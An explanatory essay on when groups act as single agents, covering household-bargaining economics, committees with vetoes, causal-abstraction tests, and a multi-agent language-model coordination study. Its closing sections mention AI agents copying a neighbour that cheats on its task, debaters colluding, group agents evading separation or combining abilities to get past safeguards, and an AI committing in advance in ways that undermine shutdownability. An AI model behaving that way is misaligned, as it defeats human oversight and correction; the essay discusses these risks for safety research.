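Chiappori's *collective model* assumes only that the family's choices are Pareto optimal. The family still maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the weights can change with prices, incomes and anything else that affects bargaining power. In the fruit example, they changed with prices. Suppose Alice gets 100 units of utility from each of her first six apples and 1 from each pear, and Bob's utilities are the reverse. At the first prices, moving a dollar from Bob to Alice would give him half an apple less and her one more pear. Their purchases therefore maximise a weighted sum only if Alice's weight is at most half of Bob's. At the second prices, her weight must be at least twice his. The purchases are Pareto optimal at both sets of prices, but no fixed pair of weights fits both.

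The two models predict different responses to price changes. Suppose the price of tea rises slightly and we give a household just enough money to make up for it. Under the unitary model, the effect on its coffee purchases must equal the effect that the same rise in the price of coffee would have on its tea purchases. Economists call this *Slutsky symmetry*. In the collective model, a price change can also shift the weights, which breaks the symmetry, but only in a limited way. A couple has just one ratio of weights, so any shift in it moves their purchases along the same line, in one direction or the other. The matrix of price effects must therefore be a symmetric matrix plus one of rank at most 1, or at most n − 1 for a household with n decision-makers.

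Martin Browning and Chiappori derived this condition and tested it on household spending in 1998, and several other researchers have since run similar tests. Chiappori and Ekeland report that the tests strongly reject symmetry for families but not for people who live alone. For couples, the tests do not reject the weaker collective condition. The contrast with single people suggests that the failure comes from having several decision-makers and not from a general defect in consumer theory.

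Passing the test doesn't prove that couples bargain efficiently. Valérie Lechene and Ian Preston showed that couples who don't cooperate, and decide separately how much to spend on shared goods, also produce a symmetric matrix plus a correction. The correction's rank can be anything from 1 to the number of shared goods, so some of these couples would pass too.

### Who receives the money

The unitary model also predicts *income pooling*, which means that a household's purchases depend on its total income, not on which partner receives it. Britain provided a test in the late 1970s, when it replaced a tax allowance for children, which usually raised the father's take-home pay, with a cash benefit for the mother. In a 1997 study using a national survey of family spending, Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to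 spending on men's clothing after the change.

The reform covered all families with children, so the original study had no comparison group, and fashions or prices might have changed at the same time. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, reproduced the result but also found a shift towards women's clothing among childless couples, whom the reform didn't affect. Hotchkiss concluded that the evidence could rule out neither bargaining nor pooling. Jennifer Ward-Batts then looked at many more goods and found that, after the reform, families with children spent more of their income on toys, pocket money and restaurant meals, and less on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff. Childless couples showed no similar shifts, which makes a general change in tastes a less likely explanation.

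A later reform allowed a better study design. Fisher (2014), in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, studied the tax credits that Britain introduced in April 2003. Before then, low-income working couples with children usually received their credit through the wages of the main earner, typically the man. In November 2002, 639,000 couples received an average of about £81 a week, while the main earner in these couples made about £201. The reform barely changed the amounts but paid the part for children to whichever partner mainly looked after them.

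Fisher compared low-income couples with middle-income ones, whom the credits did not target, before and after the change. Total spending on broad categories stayed about the same. Within those categories, low-income couples spent more on toys, games and musical instruments, and less on gambling. Some of the largest effects were on things the whole family shares, with more spending on the home and less on holidays. The effects were modest, but if couples pooled their income there would be none. Fisher thinks the effects fit a model in which partners don't fully cooperate and each favours different shared goods. If that is right, the collective model is wrong too, because such couples don't reach the Pareto frontier.

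Much official analysis still treats the household as a unit. *Gender inequality in expenditure* (2025), a study of Great Britain from 1978 to 2019, points out that economists usually assume equal sharing when they measure a policy's effects, because they can't observe who gets what inside a home. If parents spend child benefit on their children, this assumption makes the benefit look less effective than it is.

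### Committees with vetoes

Families can compromise, but a committee whose members can each block any change may get stuck. The AI researcher John Wentworth used such committees to argue that a group can be free of contradictions and still have no utility function.

Suppose two people share a pizza. One likes pepperoni, the other likes mushrooms, and each is indifferent to the other's topping. They accept a trade only if it makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off. They will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But they won't trade a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza, or the reverse.

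The pair's refusal to trade mushroom for pepperoni, or pepperoni for mushroom, does not mean they are indifferent between the two. They would gladly trade single pepperoni for a fourth topping, double pepperoni, but they would still refuse to trade mushroom for either one, or either one for mushroom. If refusing in both directions meant that two pizzas had equal utility, mushroom would have the same utility as both single and double pepperoni, which can't be right because the pair prefers the double. Their preferences therefore violate the completeness axiom.

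Yet nobody can run a money pump on them. Each trade they accept makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off, so no series of trades can return them to an earlier pizza with less money. Wentworth also argued that any system that can't be exploited in this way, but whose preferences have gaps, can be modelled as a committee of utility maximisers who each have a veto.

Wentworth's interest began with financial markets. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he recalls hoping to model a market as an expected utility maximiser, because it is so hard to extract free money from one. He then found that, according to economists, markets don't generally have a representative agent. His explanation is that the usual arguments for utility functions assume an agent's preferences don't depend on how it reached its present position. Suppose Alice loves apples and Bob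 loves pears. If Alice owns nearly everything in a market, she will accept an outsider's offer of apples for pears. If Bob owns nearly everything, he will refuse the same offer, although the market as a whole holds the same fruit. Past trades determine who is rich, so they affect which trades the market will accept next.

### Contracts that fill the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that a committee with gaps in its preferences can't be exploited but can still do worse than it needs to, and that its members have a reason to fix this in advance. In its example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

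| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up that veto, they would sometimes get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four pizzas. We can then work out how often they end up with each one:

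| Chances out of 64 | Both keep their vetoes | Both give them up | John gives his up, David does so with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| John's expected utility | 3.23 | 3.34 | 3.28 |
| David's expected utility | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.28 |

The last column shows the essay's method. John and David sign a contract, and a single random draw then decides whether David keeps his veto. They choose the probability so that anchovy is exactly as likely as before. The only net effect is to shift some probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both prefer. With other offers, giving up both vetoes for certain might hurt one of them, but this method avoids that by construction.

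After the draw, the pair has a utility function. If David gives up his veto, they rank the pizzas sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy tie. The essay argues that, in general, a contract like this can improve matters as long as some option is incomparable with two others that the group does rank. Once no such option is left, a utility function fits the group's preferences.

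However, the members' utility functions don't determine *which* contract they sign. John does better in the middle column and David in the last, and either column is better than keeping the vetoes. According to the essay, they still have to bargain over the contract, and the group's preferences could stay incomplete if bargaining broke down.

The argument also makes assumptions that a real committee might not meet. John and David must agree on how likely each offer is and keep to the contract even when it leaves one of them worse off. In the model, they also look ahead when they sign but not when they trade, since they never accept a worse pizza in the hope of exchanging it for a better one. The essay suggests replacing their utilities with the value of holding each pizza at each moment, including what they might later trade it for, but doesn't work this out in full.

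This matters for Elliott Thornley's proposal to use gaps in an AI's preferences to make it easier to design an AI that lets people shut it down. If an AI tends to fill such gaps by committing itself in advance, its designers would have to prevent that.

### Are markets optimisers?

The idea behind the contract came from a debate between Wentworth and another AI researcher, Nate Soares. Soares accepted that a market's response to an offer depends on who owns what, but thought this showed only that Wentworth was describing the outcomes too coarsely, because a market could have preferences over complete lists of who gets what. Eliashberg and Winkler describe their partnership in the same way. They start from preferences about how to divide the income and derive the partnership's attitude to the total.

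Wentworth replied that a market still misses sure gains. Suppose one available trade takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would lose nothing.

Soares answered that sufficiently capable traders would accept both, after which Alice would hand Bob a pepper. If side payments were impossible, they could still agree beforehand. Suppose they are about to receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. Each gains in expectation by promising to accept whichever comes. Soares added that the members' utility functions alone do not determine the resulting superagent, because it also depends on what each member considers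 fair.

| Argument | Side payments | Commitment | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's first view | None | None | The group can't be exploited but has no utility function |
| Soares's reply | Members can pay each other outside the market | Needed if they can't pay each other | Capable members take every sure gain, so the group acts as one agent |
| *Why Not Subagents?* | Not needed | A binding contract with a random draw | The group moves towards a single utility function |

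Wentworth and Soares moved closer to agreement. Soares granted that many existing systems are better at avoiding exploitation than at collecting sure gains, and Wentworth still thought such systems were the better model of most humans. They disagreed mainly about whether to study existing agents or the far more capable ones that might come later.

*Why Not Subagents?* turns the argument into a challenge to economists. If a market has no representative agent, its traders are missing out on gains, and someone could earn a fee by arranging contracts that capture those gains. Economists would probably reply that many such contracts cost too much to arrange or enforce. For example, workers can't easily insure themselves against a bad career, because an insurer can't tell bad luck from lack of effort.

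Missing contracts of this kind can have a detectable effect on economy-wide totals. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a model economy in which people can't fully insure themselves and can't adjust their work in small steps. They asked what single household would choose the economy's total employment and consumption at the prevailing wages. To match those totals, the household would need either preferences that keep changing or a utility function without the usual diminishing returns. Economists often find the same when they fit a single household to American data.

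## How can one test whether a group acts as one agent?

An imagined household whose preferences may change every year can match the totals of any economy, so the match is no evidence that the economy acts as one agent. The same problem arises with fixed preferences. If Alice and Bob pick Y, they maximise a utility function that gives Y a 1 and everything else a 0. They also maximise one that gives every option the same number, and Jørgensen and colleagues note that this constant function fits any behaviour.

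To test whether a group acts as one agent, we need to know how it would act if its circumstances were different. For example, a thermostat that switches on a heater when the room is below 20°C seems to want warmth. But if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would stop doing so.

### Two models of the same group

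Jørgensen and colleagues turn this idea into a formal test. They distinguish the things that happen, such as a choice or a payoff, from the *mechanisms* that produce them. The mechanism behind a choice is a policy, and the mechanism behind the weather is a set of probabilities. An agent is a policy that adapts to the other mechanisms so that it always maximises the expected value of one particular utility function. This is best-response rationality, and the framework allows other kinds. To exclude the constant utility function, they call an agent *non-trivial* only if some change in the other mechanisms would change its policy, a condition the thermostat fails.

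Testing a group takes two models. The low-level model contains every member, and the high-level model contains a single agent in their place. The comparison has four steps:

1. Match the variables. For example, Alice's vote and Bob's vote together become the pair's choice.
2. List the changes to consider, and translate each into the high-level model. A tax on X, which lowers Alice's and Bob's utilities for X, might become a cut in the pair's utility for X.
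3. Make a change in the low-level model, work out what the members would do, and translate the result into the group's terms.
4. Make the translated change in the high-level model, and work out what the single agent would do.

The high-level model is a *causal abstraction* of the low-level one if steps 3 and 4 agree both when we change nothing and for every change on the list. It is a *strong* abstraction if every change we could make to the high-level model also has a low-level counterpart.

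Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction if no member's policy ever responds to changes in other mechanisms. Any change in the single agent's circumstances corresponds to some change in the members' circumstances. Since the members' policies stay the same under that change, the group's policy does too.

The result requires the high-level model to preserve every distinction in what the group observes. Suppose Alice and Bob carry umbrellas exactly when it rains, but the high-level model records only "good" and "bad" weather and counts both rain and snow as bad. If rain comes to make up more of the bad days, the pair will carry umbrellas on a larger share of them. The pair will then seem to have changed its policy, although neither Alice nor Bob has.

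### Shared and separate goals

Two agents with identical utility functions may still fail the test. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. But if each agent only does what is best given the other's choice, they can also both end up choosing 0, since neither gains by switching alone. The low-level model therefore has two possible results, while the high-level model has one.

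The pair would pass the test if each agent chose assuming the other would adapt, because both would then choose 1. So even when there is nothing to weigh or bargain over, whether the pair is one agent depends on how the agents reason about each other as well as on their utility functions.

Members can also form one agent with a goal that none of them has. In an *actor–critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims at reward, but the system as a whole does.

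Suppose action 1 leads to a good state 70% of the time and action 0 does so 20% of the time. The good state brings a reward 90% of the time, and the bad state 10%. An accurate critic predicts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for action 1 and 0.26 for action 0, so the actor picks action 1. If we swap the two states' reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.34 for action 1 and 0.74 for action 0, so the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities.

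The proof resolves a puzzle about incentives. The system as a whole clearly has an incentive to influence the state, because the state determines the reward. Yet neither the actor nor the critic has such an incentive, according to a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram.

The single-agent description is reliable only for the changes on the list, which here covers the rewards and the effects of actions but not the critic. If someone altered the critic to favour action 0, the actor would pick it regardless of the rewards, and the high-level model wouldn't predict this. The test also compares behaviour only after it has settled. While AI agents are still learning, their strategies may cycle, and the framework doesn't describe that.

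### Countries that vote on pollution

Few real groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close some simulated groups come. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The first two terms describe the benefits of polluting, which eventually level off, and the third describes the harm. The changes to consider are cuts in the citizens' values of a, which might come from taxes or campaigning.

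In the high-level model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form but its own values of A, B and D. Only the ratios A/B and D/B affect its choice. D/B was estimated from how each country reacted when the preferences of citizens in other countries changed, except under random dictatorship, where the citizens' average was used. A neural network was then trained to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into values of A/B. The resulting predictions were tested on 500 new sets of changes, against a baseline forecast that pollution would stay the same.

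The countries used one of three voting rules. The first was the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which uses payments to make honesty worthwhile. The second picked the median vote, and the third drew one citizen at random to decide for each country. The table gives the average error, added up over the five countries:

| Voting rule | Countries as agents | Forecast of no change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
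| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result follows algebraically, because the mechanism maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities and a sum of functions of this form has the same form. Each country is therefore an agent of the assumed kind, and the remaining error comes from the network. Under the median rule, a country acts like its median voter, but a change in preferences can make someone else the median voter, so a single utility function fits the country less exactly. Under random dictatorship, no utility function for the country can predict whom the draw will select.

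These scores measure predictability, and a predictable country can be very unfair. If the same citizen always decided, the country would have that citizen's utility function and the single-agent model would fit perfectly. A random draw gives everyone the same chance of deciding but scores worst. That score also depends on when we measure it, because after the draw each country acts as one agent, as Dai's paperclip and staple AIs would after tossing their coin.

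The test is also more lenient than it looks. Once D/B is fixed, any five levels of pollution correspond to some five values of A/B, and the network can base each country's A/B on the preferences of citizens in all five countries. So it could in principle imitate any voting rule that doesn't use chance, which brings back the problem of a description that fits everything. A stricter version would let each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simple assumptions over realistic ones.

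### Ten language models guess a number

In the simulation, the researchers knew every citizen's utility function. Researchers usually don't know the utility functions of language models in a group, but they can look for signs of coordination in the record of what the models did. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a game in which ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know one another's guesses or the size of the group, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

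The game is hard for agents that think alike. Suppose ten agents need their guesses to add up to 103, and each guesses 8, for a total of 80. If they all raise their guesses to 12, the total jumps to 120, and if they all go back to 8, it returns to 80. Ten identical whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten, so some agents have to guess differently to reach 103. In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of 3 to 15, each additional member cut the odds of success by about 8%.

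The main experiment used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with an occupation, a personality and values. The third kept the personas and told each agent to think about what other agents might do.

Riedl analysed the guesses using *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. When two sources carry information about the same target, we can divide that information into three kinds. *Redundant* information is available from either source alone, as when two clocks show the same time. *Unique* information comes from only one source. *Synergistic* information is available only from both together. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin, seeing one coin gives us no information about whether the two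 match, but seeing both shows whether they do.

One of Riedl's tests measures how much synergy there is in what two agents' current guesses reveal about their next ones. Another concerns the group's error V, which is the total of the guesses minus the target. It computes

I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

where I is mutual information and X₁ to X₁₀ are the ten agents' contributions. A positive result means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the separate contributions do, even when we add up everything they reveal. The measure can miss synergy, because it subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it.

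| Prompt | Synergy | Lasting differences between agents | What three agents' guesses reveal about the next group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | Fewest | About nothing |
| Personas | Yes | More | About nothing |
| Personas and thinking about others | Yes | Most | Clearly something |

The evidence for synergy comes from pooling many groups. On the second test, the combined result was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of individual groups differed from shuffled data at the 5% level, no more than we would expect by chance. The contrast is sharper in the last column, where only groups whose agents thought about one another settled into a pattern in which the members' guesses predicted where the group was heading. Even in these groups, we learn little more from three agents than from the best two of them, so the agents seem to coordinate in pairs.

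The third prompt made groups more coordinated, but they didn't win significantly more often. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the two did in combination, and more of either increased the benefit of the other by about 27%. Riedl interprets redundancy as a sign that agents are working towards the same goal, and synergy as a sign that they have taken on complementary roles. On this reading, a shared goal and differentiated roles help only together. That fits the game, where agents must all aim for the same total but do badly if they all react to the feedback in the same way. However, the result is a statistical association from a single task, and both quantities develop while the group is getting closer to the answer, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

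Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results. A much smaller Llama model mostly swung between too high and too low. Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, sometimes looped endlessly as it tried to reconcile its own strategy with feedback that depended on everyone else.

### More than the sum of its parts

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want to make this kind of analysis the general standard. AI researchers often say that a system is "more than the sum of its parts" without saying what would prove them wrong. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They apply this test to groups of AIs, to the parts of a single language model, and to people working with an AI. In one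 study they discuss, people with an AI's help improved on questions that neither the person nor the AI could answer alone.

To apply the standard, a researcher has to choose what the parts are, which outcome to predict and how far ahead to predict it. The researcher also has to choose a definition of redundancy, because with two sources there are four unknown amounts (one redundant, two unique and one synergistic) but only three equations. Theorists have proposed many definitions, and some of the properties they want from one are incompatible. The full calculation is impractical for six or more parts, so Riedl looked at pairs and triplets. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend checking whether a finding holds under different choices.

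They see the method as a complement to causal abstraction, which identifies useful high-level variables but doesn't distinguish kinds of information. The two methods can also give different results for the same group. Identical parts that all do the same thing produce no synergy, because each supplies the same information as the rest. Yet a hundred copies of one AI working towards one goal may be the easiest group to describe as a single agent. Synergy isn't enough for agency, since Riedl's plain groups had it while showing little sign of coordination. In the guessing game, the researcher also chose the goal and built it into the measurements, so they show how well a group coordinates on a known goal but wouldn't reveal an unknown one.

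### Intent in a single decision

A reader's comment on *Hierarchical Agency* suggests that a decision shows intent if it is the *only* best decision for some utility function and some beliefs about what each decision would lead to. Requiring a single best decision excludes constant utility functions, under which all decisions are equally good. A group has *collective intent* if its members' joint decision meets the same condition. This test needs neither experiments nor long records.

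Suppose two agents each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose the toss. Being unpredictable can be best for each agent if each believes that the other will counter any definite choice. Together, the two tosses make all four combinations of heads and tails equally likely. If nothing outside the pair reacts to what they do, no utility function makes this their only best joint decision, because the average of four utilities is never higher than the highest of them. So the pair has no collective intent, even though each agent has intent. If both choose heads instead, the pair does have collective intent, since a utility function could assign 1 to two heads and 0 to everything else.

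Under this criterion, a group that tosses a coin to be fair has no collective intent either. Two strangers who always choose heads pass, although the causal test would reject them because their policies never respond to anything. The reader calls the model extremely simplistic and thinks a full theory would first need a better account of individual agents.

### Group agents that nobody designed

AI agents can start to behave alike without having a goal as a group. Suppose one agent in a network cheats on its task and gets away with it. Its neighbours copy it, their neighbours do the same, and soon most of the network is cheating. Imitation is enough to explain this. To show that such a network had a goal, an experimenter would have to change its circumstances, perhaps by preventing some agents from cheating, and find that the others compensated.

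The distinction matters for safety because the two problems need different remedies. Separating agents from bad examples may stop a habit from spreading. But a group with a goal might find a way around the separation, and inspecting its members one by one might not reveal the goal. Jørgensen and colleagues also worry that agents with harmless abilities could combine them to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

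Some safety methods depend on agents not acting as one. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question to help a judge find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters colluded as one agent with a different aim. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that proofs like theirs will help rule out such collusion, but their current result covers only members whose policies never respond to changes in other mechanisms, so it does not apply to debaters that learn from each other's strategies.

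*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, considers groups of AIs as one possible route to superintelligence. A fully automated corporation, for instance, might have beliefs and motives that differ from those of the AIs in it. Developers could build such a group on purpose, or it could emerge unplanned from the market for AI services. It might be more centralised than any human organisation, because its members could be copies of one AI and exchange information so quickly that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee.

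This possibility complicates Eric Drexler's proposal that many narrow AI services could be a safer alternative to one superintelligence. Jørgensen and colleagues note that the safety of this approach depends on keeping the services from becoming an unwanted group agent. The actor–critic system shows that a group can pursue a goal that none of its parts has, but the system's designers chose that goal and knew which variables to examine. Someone looking for an unintended group agent would first have to guess which systems belong to it and what goal it might pursue.
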